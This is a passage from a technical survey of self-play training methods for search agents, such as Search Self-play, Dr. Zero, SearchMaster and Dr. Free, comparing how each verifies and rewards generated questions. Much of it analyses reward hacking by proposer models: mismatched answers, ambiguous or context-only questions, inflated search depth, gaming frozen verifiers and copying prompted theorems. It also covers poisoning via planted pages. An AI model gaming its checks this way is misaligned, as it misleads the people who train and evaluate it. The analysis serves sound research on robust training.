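Wu and colleagues give the example of a path from Einstein to ETH Zurich, Zurich, Switzerland and finally Bern. The proposer could ask for the capital of the country where Einstein's university is located. But it could also ask for the capital of Switzerland, ignoring the earlier steps. Pseudo multi-hop questions remain possible because the proposer doesn't have to use all the connections in the path, even though they are real.

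They prepared 50,000 of these small graphs, with path lengths spread almost evenly between three and seven. Training starts with the largest graphs, which give an inexperienced proposer more facts to use, and moves towards smaller ones.

The gains did not come from the new answers alone. When Wu and colleagues ran ordinary Search Self-play with the last item of each path as the answer, but without showing the proposer the path, the average score fell slightly, from 47.1 to 46.3 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 54.4 to 53.7 for a model already trained with Search-R1.

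Adding the paths, with the solver's reward unchanged, raised Qwen3-8B's average only from 54.9 to 55.2. This small change hides two larger ones. HotpotQA rose from 57.4 to 59.3, while PopQA, a single-hop benchmark, fell from 58.2 to 55.8. As with Dr. Zero's larger model, a mix of questions that helped on one kind of benchmark cost something on the other. (The full method adds a second use of the paths, as partial credit for the solver.)

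Wu and colleagues also tested the questions separately from the model that wrote them. They had several proposers each make 20,000 attempts at writing a question, then trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each proposer's valid questions. Questions from their own proposer produced a better solver on HotpotQA than questions from Search Self-play. Their proposer also wrote more valid questions (12,357 against 11,077), which may explain part of the difference. Questions from Search-R1, a strong solver that never trained as a proposer, led to slightly lower accuracy than the untrained baseline, so being a strong solver evidently isn't enough to write useful training questions.

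### How much outside help each method needs

All four methods need a pretrained model, a search engine and a collection of documents. They differ in what else the proposer receives.

| Method | What the proposer receives | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | An answer and a number of searches | Existing question-answering training sets |
| Dr. Zero | A passage and a number of hops | Unlabelled Wikipedia text |
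| SearchMaster | A document | A collection of about 15 million unlabelled documents |
| Knowledge-graph paths | An answer, a path leading to it and side branches | Wikidata, with DeepSeek-V3.2 choosing the links |

The answers in Search Self-play come from datasets that people built, so Lu and colleagues' description of the method as working without supervision is true only of the questions. Two of those datasets also supply benchmarks on which Lu and colleagues test the agent, so the proposer writes questions about the kinds of people, places and dates that the benchmarks cover. A control experiment by Wu and colleagues roughly measures how much this helps. Replacing those answers with ones from Wikidata lowered scores by less than one point on average, so the advantage is probably small.

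Dr. Zero and SearchMaster require the least to start, since any text will do. The drawback is that the proposer may guess the answer. Yue and colleagues give a three-hop example about Australian football in which the proposer took the recorded answer, a player's name, from "historical knowledge" (the phrase in its reasoning) and only then searched for support.

Knowledge-graph paths need the most preparation. Wu and colleagues loaded a 1.7-terabyte copy of Wikidata, with about 120 million items, onto a server with a terabyte of memory. Indexing it took about ten hours, and generating the paths took another five. This happens only once and requires no new human labelling, but it relies on facts that volunteers have already organized and on an outside model to choose among them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the paths' quality depends on how well that model chooses.

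## How questions are checked, and how the check is exploited

A Search Self-play proposer, which is rewarded when the solver fails, can earn a high reward by writing a question that doesn't fit its recorded answer. Suppose the program supplies the answer "Chicago", and the proposer asks where the company that distributed XXXTentacion's "Revenge" is based. A good solver correctly answers San Francisco on all five attempts, the judge marks all five wrong, and the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1. A difficult but valid question that the solver answers correctly once in five attempts would earn only 0.8 and take more skill to write.

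Lu and colleagues screen questions with a set of rules and then with a reading test. The rules, which take almost no compute, discard a question if the program can't find it between the right tags, if it is empty or very short, if it contains the recorded answer, or if the proposer never searched. The Chicago question passes all of these rules as long as the proposer ran any search.

The reading test is called RAG verification, after retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of giving a model documents to answer from. It has three steps.

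1. The program collects every passage that the proposer's searches returned.
2. It gives a model the question and the passages, but not the recorded answer. The model can't search, and its prompt allows at most 50 words of reasoning.
3. A judge compares the model's answer with the recorded one, and the program keeps the question only if they match.

If the proposer looked up Empire Distribution, the passages place the company in San Francisco. The model then answers "San Francisco", which doesn't match "Chicago", so the question never reaches the solver.

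Lu and colleagues describe the solver itself as taking this test, but in their experiments the default test-taker was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is more than four times as large as the 7-billion-parameter models they mostly trained. They used the larger model to sample questions more efficiently. The smaller agents therefore had some help from a stronger model, and a question could pass even if the solver would have misread the same passages.

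### Rejection instead of a combined reward

The whole arrangement can be written as one objective:

min over u, max over v: E[r(ρ, a)], subject to E[r(σ, a)] = 1

Here u is the proposer, v is the solver and a is the recorded answer. The symbol ρ stands for an attempt in which the solver searches, and σ for an answer given from the proposer's passages without searching. The function r is 1 if an answer matches a and 0 if it doesn't, and E is the average. The solver is trained to raise its accuracy when it searches. The proposer is trained to lower that accuracy, but may only use questions that are always answered correctly from its passages.

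Training on both aims at once proved inefficient because, as Lu and colleagues explain, the contest over search is useful only if the question is correct. In an invented example, the proposer earns the result of the reading test (1 or 0) plus 1 minus the solver's average score. A valid question that the solver answers correctly in two of five attempts earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The Chicago question earns 0 + 1 = 1, the same as a valid question that the solver always answers correctly (1 + 0). Because the share of questions passing the checks started near 0%, most of the reward early in training would have gone to bad questions.

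A question that fails the reading test is rejected and earns nothing, however badly the solver would have done on it. This has the same effect as multiplying the two parts of the reward instead of adding them.

The formula requires the reader to answer correctly every time, but the published algorithm is more lenient and draws only one answer per question. If the reader would match a bad question's recorded answer by luck one time in ten, the question passes the check that often.

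How much this matters depends on how many bad questions the proposer writes. Suppose, for illustration, that the test passes 90% of good questions and 10% of bad ones. If 90 of every 100 proposals are bad, 9 bad questions and 9 good ones get through, so half of the training questions are bad. Once only 50 of every 100 are bad, 5 bad questions and 45 good ones get through, and the bad share falls to 10%. Any imperfect filter leaves a larger share of bad questions in the training set when more of the proposals are bad. Requiring two or three correct readings would help, but it would take more model calls.

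### Questions that only work beside the documents

The reading test creates a new exploit, because the proposer now does best by writing questions that are easy to answer with its passages and impossible without them. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the proposer looks up five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The reader compares the five birth dates and names the right person, so the question passes. The solver doesn't know which five people the question refers to, so it fails every attempt and the proposer again gets a reward of 1.

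They fix this by mixing unrelated documents into the reader's passages. The program picks these at random from other searches in the same batch, and the proposer doesn't know which ones it will pick. If one of them mentions somebody born before all five, the reader may name that person instead, and the program rejects the question. Suppose each added document has a one-in-four chance of mentioning such a person. With four added documents, the question passes only about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The added documents don't change the answer to a question such as "Who designed Castle Drogo?"

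The repair works less well on an example of hacking in Lu and colleagues' appendix. The proposer started from the answer "Otis Williams" and searched for that name. The results covered Williams, who founded the Motown group The Temptations; an actor who played him on television; and the bandleader Johnny Otis. The proposer's entire question was "Temptations singer".

The Temptations have had many singers, but the passages prominently feature only Otis Williams, so a reader would choose him. The solver was not given the passages. In one attempt it searched three times, found several members and settled on David Ruffin, which the judge would mark wrong even though Ruffin sang with the group. In another attempt it searched four times and answered "Otis Williams", which matched the expected answer.

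Random documents would probably not have prevented this. A passage about a Devon castle or a Canadian politician doesn't mention another Temptations singer, so the reader would still have only one candidate. Unrelated documents expose a question whose answer depends on which documents are in the set, such as one about the oldest or largest item. The reader needs more documents on the same subject to spot a question with several answers. Searching for the question's own words would have supplied them, since the solver's first query returned a page on Terry Weeks, another Temptations lead singer.

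The solver's results are also a misleading measure of the question's difficulty. In both printed attempts, the solver found the relevant pages but had to guess which singer the question referred to. One guess was wrong and the other right, which makes the question look moderately hard, and training on such a question rewards the lucky guess.

The problem comes partly from searching for the answer by name, because the results then feature that answer more than its rivals. Neither the rules nor the reading test enforces the prompt's instruction not to start with such a search.

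### What the reading test contributes

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the reading test and with each of four versions of it. The table gives average accuracy separately for the three single-hop benchmarks and the four multi-hop ones. The top row gives the averages of the scores they report for the model before training.

| Set-up | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
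| Trained without the reading test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Reading test, no added documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Reading test, 1 added document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Reading test, 4 added documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Reading test, 7 added documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the test, self-play achieved almost nothing. With it, single-hop accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points whichever version they used, which is strong evidence that bad questions had been spoiling the training. (SearchMaster's developers and others have since studied what happens to training when filters of this kind are missing or weak, which belongs with the account of collapse.)

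The multi-hop results are much weaker. Compared with training without the test, accuracy rose by 1.5 points with no added documents, 0.2 with one and 4.9 with four, but fell by 0.8 with seven. Only the gain with four is clear. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to the reader failing on good questions when given so much irrelevant text. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why one document did worse than none.

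Some of this unevenness is probably chance. The evaluation used 500 questions per benchmark and all 125 in Bamboogle, which gives the multi-hop average a standard error of about 1.4 points. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, and the table has no error bars. The main results also use four documents, a setting chosen because it scored best on these same benchmarks. The best of several noisy scores is usually partly luck, so the real benefit of the added documents is probably smaller than the table suggests.

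The test may also favour simple questions. It doesn't measure how many passages the reader needed, so pseudo multi-hop questions are about the easiest kind to pass. Limiting the reader to 50 words of reasoning makes it even harder for questions that need a long chain of reasoning to pass. This filter would remove wrong answers but admit many questions that need only one lookup, which would be consistent with a large gain on single-hop benchmarks and a small one elsewhere.

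By the end of training, the share of the proposer's questions that passed had risen to about half. Lu and colleagues take the increase as evidence that the questions got better, and the benchmark gains suggest that many did. But the program trains the proposer only on questions that pass, so the proposer would also learn any habit that gets bad questions past this particular reader, and the pass rate would rise in either case. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that the test throws out some valid questions, which they accept in order to keep the remaining ones reliable.

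### A frozen verifier and a closed-book test

SearchMaster also screens each question before the solver sees it, with a frozen copy of the starting model as verifier. Tan and colleagues apply four filters:

- **Tool use:** The proposer must have run enough searches and opened enough documents.
- **Format:** The output must include a question, an answer and an evidence chain with at least two items.
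- **Validity:** The verifier judges whether the question is valid, whether the proposer's search record supports the answer, and whether the chain is logically sound.
- **Parametric knowledge:** The program removes questions that the verifier can answer without tools, from what the model learned in its original training.

In Search Self-play's reading test, the reader has to produce the recorded answer without having seen it. SearchMaster's validity filter instead gives a verifier both the answer and the proposer's argument for it, and the verifier decides whether the argument holds. This allows it to reject a faulty argument that happens to reach a correct answer, which the reading test would miss. The verifier may also be easier to persuade, since a fluent argument with a gap in the middle can look sound to a model that has already been given the answer.

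Freezing the verifier keeps the standard constant. If the model being trained also judged its own questions, it could become more lenient during training, and the rising approval would look like progress. But a frozen verifier never improves, so the proposer can exploit its consistent mistakes throughout training. The 32-billion-parameter reader in Search Self-play has the same weakness, although it is more capable to begin with.

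Tan and colleagues give rejected questions low rewards instead of discarding them. The proposer gets −0.5 if it used its tools too little, 0 if its output is incomplete, and 0.1 if its question is invalid or needs no tools. These rewards affect training because GRPO compares eight questions written from the same document. If seven fail the validity filter and the eighth gets 0.8, the advantages are about −0.38 for each failure and +2.65 for the success. The proposer therefore learns to avoid questions that fail, whereas in Search Self-play it learns nothing from them.

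The simplest exploit also earns a low reward here. If the Chicago question passed the verifier and no solver attempt matched its answer, the proposer would receive 0.2, close to the bottom of the scale.

The parametric-knowledge filter removes questions that a model can answer from memory, and it catches faults that the other checks miss. It could remove the question about the grey alien in *American Dad!*, which easily passes a reading test. It could also remove the question about spot welds, which nearly gives away its answer. A rule against questions containing the exact answer would miss that one because the wording is slightly different.

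This filter also raises the share of questions with wrong recorded answers. Such questions nearly always pass, because the verifier's memory is unlikely to contain the same mistake. The correct questions it removes are exactly those whose answers that memory could have confirmed. If 10 of 100 questions have wrong answers and the filter removes 30 of the 90 correct ones, the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to about 14%. The filter is still useful, since an agent learns little about searching from questions it can answer without searching, but it makes the validity filter more important.

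### Relying on the pass rate

To save model calls, Dr. Zero relies on its prompt and the solver's pass rate instead of a separate verifier. Yue and colleagues give no difficulty reward when every attempt fails, so the Chicago question would earn the proposer none, and the solver would learn nothing false from it.

An ambiguous question can earn a difficulty reward. If the question is "Temptations singer" and two of five attempts happen to give the recorded answer, "Otis Williams", it counts as hard but solvable. The pass rate can rule out a question that no attempt answers as recorded, but it can't show why some attempts succeeded.

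The pass rate can also make a shared guess look like confirmation. In the Australian football example, if the solver tends to guess Robert Harvey, as the proposer did, some of its attempts will match the proposer's answer whether or not that answer is right.

The reading test might not have caught this one either. Its passages would have included results from a search for Harvey's name, alongside the 1988 and 2000 grand finals. The reader would probably have picked him for the same reason it would pick Otis Williams.

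### Majority votes as labels

R-Zero's maths questions have no retrieved passages to check against, so Huang and colleagues use the solver's most common answer as the label, even though that answer may be wrong.

Voting improves labels when the model is usually right and worsens them when it is usually wrong. Suppose each of five independent attempts gives either the correct answer or one common mistake. If each attempt is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. At 60% per attempt, the majority is right about 68% of the time, and at 40%, only about 32%. Real mistakes are more varied, which helps the correct answer win, but attempts by one model are also less independent, which reduces the benefit of voting.

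A proposer rewarded for difficulty writes more questions on which voting fails. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, R-Zero's reward is highest when the most common answer gets exactly half of the votes, so the system favours questions whose labels the solver is least sure of.

In *AERO* (2026), another method in which a model generates its own reasoning problems, the accuracy of majority-vote labels fell to 35.06% by the last of five rounds of training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. AERO's own labelling method, Independent Counterfactual Correction, also became less accurate but remained much more accurate than voting. *AERO* attributes the decline to the generator's move towards harder problems. The 35.06% figure shows a weakness of voting, but it comes from AERO's questions and doesn't measure the accuracy of R-Zero's labels.

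*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Its model labels questions from an existing unlabelled pool, and those labels became steadily more accurate over three rounds. The absence of a proposer making the questions harder as the model improved may explain the contrast, although the two methods differ in other ways too. Self-generated labels therefore don't have to become less accurate, but the risk is greater when the same loop keeps making the questions harder.

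Lu and colleagues consider their reading test more credible than a majority vote. The reasoning is sound, because passages from a search engine can contradict a mistake that all of the solver's attempts share. However, their ablation compares the test only with no test, so it doesn't measure the advantage over a majority vote.

### Agreement, truth and uniqueness

The four methods test different things, and each leaves a gap.

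| Method | What the checker works from | What a question must do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | The question, the proposer's search results and four unrelated documents | Lead the reader to the recorded answer | A question with several answers, only one of which the proposer retrieved |
| SearchMaster | The question, answer, evidence chain and search record | Look valid and supported, and need tools | A wrong answer with a convincing chain |
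| Dr. Zero | The solver's attempts | Match in some attempts but not all, to earn a difficulty reward | An ambiguous question, or a guess that both roles share |
| R-Zero | The solver's attempts | Produce a most common answer | A mistake that most attempts share |

At best, the reading test and the validity filter establish that the recorded answer agrees with the text the proposer retrieved, not that the text is true. Search Self-play searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a question about who currently holds an office can pass every check with an answer that is years out of date. Starting from an answer supplied by people doesn't solve this. If the supplied answer is "Chicago" and the proposer relies on a page that wrongly places a company there, it will write a question whose correct answer is somewhere else.

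A planted page has the same effect as a mistaken one. If a false page places Empire Distribution in Boston, the proposer records "Boston" and the reader's answer matches.

If the solver's searches return both the false page and a genuine one, its five attempts may split, for example with two answering Boston and three answering San Francisco. The proposer then gets a reward of 0.6, as it would for a good question of moderate difficulty. Under Lu and colleagues' version of GRPO, the Boston attempts get an advantage of +0.6 and the San Francisco attempts get −0.4, so training favours the answer from the false page. The documents added in the ablation were unrelated to the question, not false, so the scores don't show how well the reading test handles misinformation.

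Evidence that a question has other answers usually lies outside the proposer's documents, but the solver's attempts contain some of it. On the Chicago question, the solver answers San Francisco in all five attempts, which suggests that the recorded answer is wrong. On "Temptations singer", it names different members of the same group, which suggests that the question is ambiguous. If a question were merely hard, the failed attempts would probably be more scattered or end without an answer. Search Self-play, SearchMaster and Dr. Zero only count how many attempts match the recorded answer. For subjects where answers are harder to verify, Yue and colleagues suggest adding signals such as answer ambiguity and uncertainty in the search results. Comparing the failed attempts would be an easy first step, since the solver has already produced them.

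## How difficulty is rewarded, and what passes for difficulty

Most methods calculate the proposer's reward from the share of solver attempts that match the recorded answer. The solver learns nothing from questions it always or never gets right, so the most useful questions should lie in between. But a solver can miss a question for reasons unrelated to how much searching or reasoning the question requires.

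### Turning a pass rate into a reward

Suppose the solver attempts a question n times and k of the attempts match the recorded answer. Three of the systems described so far reward the proposer as follows.

- **Search Self-play:** 1 − k/n, for any question that passes the reading test.
- **Dr. Zero:** (n − k)/(n − 1) if k is between 1 and n − 1, and 0 otherwise.
- **R-Zero:** 1 − |2k/n − 1|, where k is the number of attempts that gave the most common answer, since R-Zero uses that answer as its label.

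| Matches out of five | Search Self-play | Dr. Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top row can't occur in R-Zero, because the most common answer always has at least one vote. It can occur when a method applies the same formula to a recorded answer, as in the baseline SearchMaster compares against. Absolute Zero's rule is 1 − k/n with the top row set to zero. Dr. Zero's rule multiplies that by n/(n − 1), so a single success earns 1.

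Dr. Zero's column peaks at one match in five, but a question with a true pass rate of 20% isn't the proposer's best choice. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward over many such questions is

1.25 × [(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁵]

The average difficulty reward is highest, at about 0.67, when the solver's chance of answering correctly, p, is about 0.33. At p = 0.2, all five attempts fail about a third of the time, and the proposer then gets no difficulty reward. Under Search Self-play's rule, the average reward is 1 − p, so the proposer does best with questions that the solver never answers correctly. R-Zero's rule gives the highest reward at p = 0.5.

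Yue and colleagues tested whether the shape of the curve matters by training the 3-billion-parameter model twice, for one round each, once with their own rule and once with a parabola that peaks when about half the attempts succeed. The average score was 0.304 with their rule and 0.295 with the parabola, and they conclude that their rule gives a better signal. However, the whole difference comes from Bamboogle, where the parabola led to nine fewer correct answers out of 125. On the other six benchmarks, the average was 0.320 with the parabola and 0.318 with their rule, so the test provides almost no evidence for either shape.

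### When an ambiguous question pays as well as a hard one

The choice of curve also can't fix a more basic problem. Suppose the question is again "Temptations singer", with "Otis Williams" as the recorded answer, and the solver always finds five members of the group and picks one at random. It then matches the recorded answer 20% of the time. The table compares this question with a sound one that the solver answers correctly half the time, giving the probability of each outcome over five attempts.

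| Matches | Dr. Zero's reward | Ambiguous question (20%) | Sound question (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 32.8% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 41.0% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 20.5% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 5.1% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| 5 | 0.00 | under 0.1% | 3.1% |
| **Average reward** | | **0.59** | **0.59** |

Dr. Zero gives the two questions the same reward, plus up to 0.5 for correct formatting and tool calls, which both can earn in full. Under Search Self-play's rule, the ambiguous question would receive a higher reward than the other, 0.80 against 0.50, if it passed the reading test.

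R-Zero's formula, applied to the recorded answer, would give the ambiguous question only 0.37 and the sound one 0.63, because it gives less reward for low pass rates in general. If the ambiguous question had two equally likely answers instead of five, the solver would match the recorded one half the time and the proposer would earn 0.63, the same as for the sound question. Any rule that depends only on k has this weakness, because two questions with the same pass rate earn the same average reward whatever the reason for the failures.

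Ambiguous questions are also easier to write. The proposer only has to leave out a detail, whereas a sound question that the solver gets right half the time requires an estimate of what the solver can find and combine.

Pseudo multi-hop questions are rewarded in the same way, because a one-page lookup with an obscure subject can have the same pass rate as a question that requires three connected documents.

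### Rewarding the depth of the search

SearchMaster replaces most of the pass-rate reward with a measure of how much searching a question takes. The solver makes eight attempts. If none or all of them succeed, the proposer gets 0.2. Otherwise Tan and colleagues calculate

reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1)

where h is the smallest number of distinct search queries in any successful attempt. If the quickest successful attempt used three queries, the proposer gets 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44. If it used nine, the proposer gets 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92. The reward stops rising at ten queries, so the proposer gains nothing by making a question endlessly long.

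Tan and colleagues use the minimum because one quick success shows that a shortcut exists. If six attempts succeed with nine queries each, a seventh succeeds with two and the eighth fails, the reward is only 0.36.

Early in training, h rose under both the depth reward and the baseline's pass-rate reward, which used R-Zero's formula. Under the pass-rate reward, h later fell and settled at 2 to 3, because that reward did not push the proposer to keep the searches long as the solver improved. Under the depth reward, h stayed at 8 to 10.

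By itself, this result mainly shows that the proposer responded to the incentive, since h is the rewarded quantity and it settled just below the cap. The solver's scores are better evidence that the questions were useful. On BrowseComp-Plus, switching from the pass-rate reward to the depth reward raised accuracy from 45.18% to 52.89%. With the evidence-chain prompt, the same switch raised it from 53.25% to 57.71%. The benchmark has 830 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the larger gain.

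### How a proposer could inflate depth

Several distinct queries can belong to the same step. In the George Smith example from Search Self-play, the solver made three slightly reworded searches for the same article, and this rule would count them as three. A proposer could therefore earn a high reward by describing one obscure page in words that the search engine matches badly. Comparing the birth dates of ten people would also take about ten queries, though each would be the same simple lookup.

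Ambiguity can also raise the reward. A solver that doesn't know which person a question refers to may look up several candidates before choosing one. If each of eight attempts has a 20% chance of matching the expected answer, an ambiguous question will produce both successes and failures about 83% of the time, and in those cases the proposer earns the depth reward.

Taking the minimum also favours questions with few successes, even though the pass rate isn't in the formula. Suppose successful attempts at a question use anywhere from four to ten queries, with equal probability. If one attempt succeeds, h averages 7 and the reward averages 0.76. If four succeed, h is the smallest of four counts and averages about 5, and the reward averages about 0.60. A question the solver rarely gets right therefore looks deeper, whatever the reason for the failures.

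At least the solver has no direct incentive to help inflate the count, because it isn't rewarded for extra queries. GLM-5 also labeled most of the trained proposer's questions as true multi-hop, which suggests that padding didn't dominate. But those labels don't cover every weakness, since a question can require several documents and still be ambiguous.

### The case against difficulty rewards

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang et al., 2026) argues that proposers don't need difficulty rewards. A training question for multi-hop search should require evidence from several documents, but a pass rate only measures how well the current solver does. The solver can fail a question that needs only one document, or answer a supposedly multi-hop question by a shortcut. Measuring the pass rate also takes several full search attempts for every candidate question.

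To see what questions a difficulty reward produces, researchers reproduced Dr. Zero with two models and examined 33,923 questions from each. The table covers only questions labelled as having two to four hops.

| Model | Questions labelled multi-hop | Written without any search | Answer already in the starting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 20,201 | 99.995% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20,321 | 84.73% | 83.9% |

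With the smaller model, the proposer searched for only one of the 20,201 questions. One of its "three-hop" questions was "What is the fundamental group of a topological group G?" The recorded answer was "Abelian", which the starting passage states outright.

The difficulty reward gives the proposer little reason to do better. The solver can't see the starting passage, so it may well find the page on only some attempts. The proposer then earns the same difficulty reward as for a real chain, and it loses at most part of the formatting reward by skipping the searches.

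These are reproductions and may not match the original exactly. The examples that Yue and colleagues print include multi-hop questions whose proposer did search, as the prompt requires. But some of those questions needed only one lookup, so the two accounts agree that the weakness exists, though not on how common it is.

### Comparing full evidence with shortcuts

Dr. Free changes what the proposer receives and how it is rewarded. The program draws chains of one to three links from Wikidata5M, a collection of about 20.6 million facts from Wikidata, and attaches a Wikipedia passage to each item. It drops chains that revisit an item, contain an ambiguous name, or use a relation outside a list of about 40 that usually have one answer. It also checks that the search engine can retrieve the pages along the chain. The proposer then writes a question from the chain and its passages, without searching.

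The reward then tests whether the question needs those passages. A scoring model, which Qian and colleagues call the anchor, reads the question, some context and the recorded answer. It doesn't generate anything. The program reads off the probability that the anchor gives each token of the answer and averages the logarithms:

ℓ(context) = (1/T) × Σ log P(token t of the answer | question, context, earlier answer tokens)

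Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. For a multi-hop question, the program calculates ℓ with the full set of passages and again with each of several shortcuts:

- no passages, to test whether the anchor knows the answer from memory
- the starting passage alone
- the results of one search that uses the question as its query
- each passage in the chain by itself

The gain is the full-evidence score minus the best shortcut score:

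g = ℓ(full) − max ℓ(shortcut)

The proposer receives a gain reward of 3 × tanh(g/3) for a question with a positive gain g, and none if the gain is zero or negative. This reward is close to g when g is small and levels off at 3. The proposer also gets up to 0.2 for format, and it can receive the gain reward only if the format is perfect and the answer appears in a passage other than the starting one. One-hop questions use a simpler test that compares having the results of one search with having no passages.

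As an invented example, suppose the question is "Where is the company that distributed 'Revenge' based?" The anchor gives "San Francisco" an average token probability of 0.8 with both passages, 0.4 with only the passage about Empire Distribution, the distributor, and less with every other shortcut. Then g = log(0.8/0.4) = 0.69, and the gain reward is about 0.68. If the question were "Where is Empire Distribution based?", the anchor would give the answer 0.8 with the passage about Empire Distribution alone, so the gain would be zero.

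The test can also reject a good question. If San Francisco is the only city in the passage about Empire Distribution, the anchor may guess it for the longer question without identifying the company that distributed the single. The probability it gives San Francisco with that passage alone might then also be 0.8, and the proposer would get no reward for a question that requires both steps.

### What Dr. Free's new reward achieved

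With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Dr. Free's average exact-match score was 0.375, compared with 0.326 for Dr. Zero. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.401 and 0.372. Nearly all the gain came from multi-hop benchmarks. The smaller model's multi-hop average rose from 0.220 to 0.315, while its single-hop average fell slightly, from 0.467 to 0.456. Across five models, the multi-hop gain ranged from 1.7 to 9.5 points. Qian and colleagues repeated the training three times with each Qwen2.5 model, and every run beat Dr. Zero's reported average.

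Training the proposer was 7 to 10 times faster because computing the reward doesn't require the solver to attempt the questions. The solver still has to search during its own training, so a whole round with the 3-billion-parameter model was only about 2.6 times faster.

The ablations with that model help separate the two changes. Yue and colleagues reported the score in the first row, and Qian and colleagues ran the experiments for the other rows.

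| Source of questions | Proposer's reward | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's own searches (Dr. Zero) | Difficulty | 0.326 |
| Proposer's own searches | Gain | 0.335 |
| Knowledge-graph chains | None (untrained proposer) | 0.306 |
| Knowledge-graph chains | Difficulty | 0.343 |
| Knowledge-graph chains | Difficulty and gain | 0.340 |
| Knowledge-graph chains | Gain (Dr. Free) | 0.375 |

Neither change does much without the other. Adding a difficulty reward to the gain made the result worse, which supports the claim that a proposer doesn't need one. But with the same chains, the difficulty reward on its own raised the score from 0.306 for an untrained proposer to 0.343, more than half of the gain reward's improvement.

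Qian and colleagues also had GPT-4o try to answer 100 multi-hop questions from each of three systems. They gave it one kind of shortcut at a time and hid the recorded answer. The table shows how often it reached that answer.

| System | No passages | Starting passage | One search | Any single passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17% | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Chains with difficulty reward | 48% | 20% | 45% | 51% |
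| Dr. Free | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

The differences are far too large to be chance, and GPT-4o took no part in training. The middle row shows that a real chain of facts isn't enough to prevent shortcuts, since half of those questions could be answered from a single passage. However, the audit counts a shortcut only when GPT-4o's answer matches the recorded one, so a question that is garbled, ambiguous or has a wrong recorded answer would usually show no shortcut. Without a matching test on the full evidence, we can't tell from the low rates in the last row how many questions were sound.

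### Ways around the gain reward

The gain reward depends heavily on which shortcuts the program checks. When Qian and colleagues removed the starting passage from the checks, the average score fell from 0.375 to 0.316. Removing the single passages instead gave 0.321, and removing the memory test gave 0.330. All three scores are below the 0.343 that the difficulty reward achieved with the same chains, so checking only some shortcuts can be worse than checking none. This is probably because the proposer learns to write questions with whichever shortcut is unchecked. Removing the one-search test did less harm, with a score of 0.360.

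The full list has gaps too. For a three-hop chain, it includes each passage alone but no pairs, so a question that needs only two of the passages can still earn a gain. It also can't include pages outside the chain, except those that one search returns.

Ambiguous questions can also survive, as they can in Search Self-play's reading test, because the full passages contain the recorded answer. Dr. Free tries to prevent ambiguity earlier by allowing only relations that usually have one answer, but the list includes occupations, employers and awards, and many people have several of each. One of the printed questions asks for the country of the shipwreck discussed in Hugh Edwards's book, without saying which book. Another, built from a three-link chain through Jamaica and its airport, asks for the creator of the James Bond novels, so anyone who knows that it was Ian Fleming can ignore the rest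 of the question.

Another risk comes from the anchor, which is the untrained model in the first round and the previous round's solver in each later round. Qian and colleagues tried keeping the untrained model as the anchor in the second round. The solver's training reward went up, which made this run look better than the one with an updated anchor, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.3626 to 0.2434. With the updated anchor, the held-out score barely changed, from 0.3780 to 0.3734. They suggest that the proposer had learned to write questions that suited the fixed anchor and were too easy to be useful.

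### Rewarding questions that help with other tasks

Researchers working on code and mathematics have tried to reward problems more directly for their value as training data. One method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on some generated problems and measures how much the copy improves. This is slow because every batch of problems requires its own training runs.

*CompassPlay* (2026) estimates the improvement without training a copy. It uses gradients, which describe how changing each of the model's parameters would affect its error on a problem. The program calculates one gradient for a candidate problem, g, and another for a set of trusted reference problems, g_ref. For a small training step of size η on the candidate, the error on the reference problems falls by approximately

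η × (g · g_ref)

If the gradients from the candidate problem and the reference problems point in similar directions, practice on the candidate should help with the reference problems. The dot product of the two gradients measures this alignment, but it also grows with the size of the candidate's gradient, g, so a proposer could raise it without improving the direction. The reward is therefore the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1 and ignores their size. A problem can earn this reward only if the solver succeeds on some but not all attempts.

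One experiment used Absolute Zero's Python puzzles, with 32 mathematics problems as the reference. The table shows average accuracy over three runs with each trained proposer and over one run in which only the solver was trained.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Gradient alignment's gain over the difficulty reward is fairly clear on coding but less certain on mathematics, because the gradient-alignment runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. Computing the gradients also increased the compute needed for training by about a third. When both methods used 69 GPU-hours, gradient alignment led by about one point on coding and less than one on mathematics.

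*CompassPlay* also describes an exploit of its own reward. In a second experiment, the model wrote and proved theorems in Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The proposer was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved, and that proof served as the reference. The easiest way to write a problem with a similar gradient is to copy the one shown. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies of the ones in the prompt, many with only the names changed.

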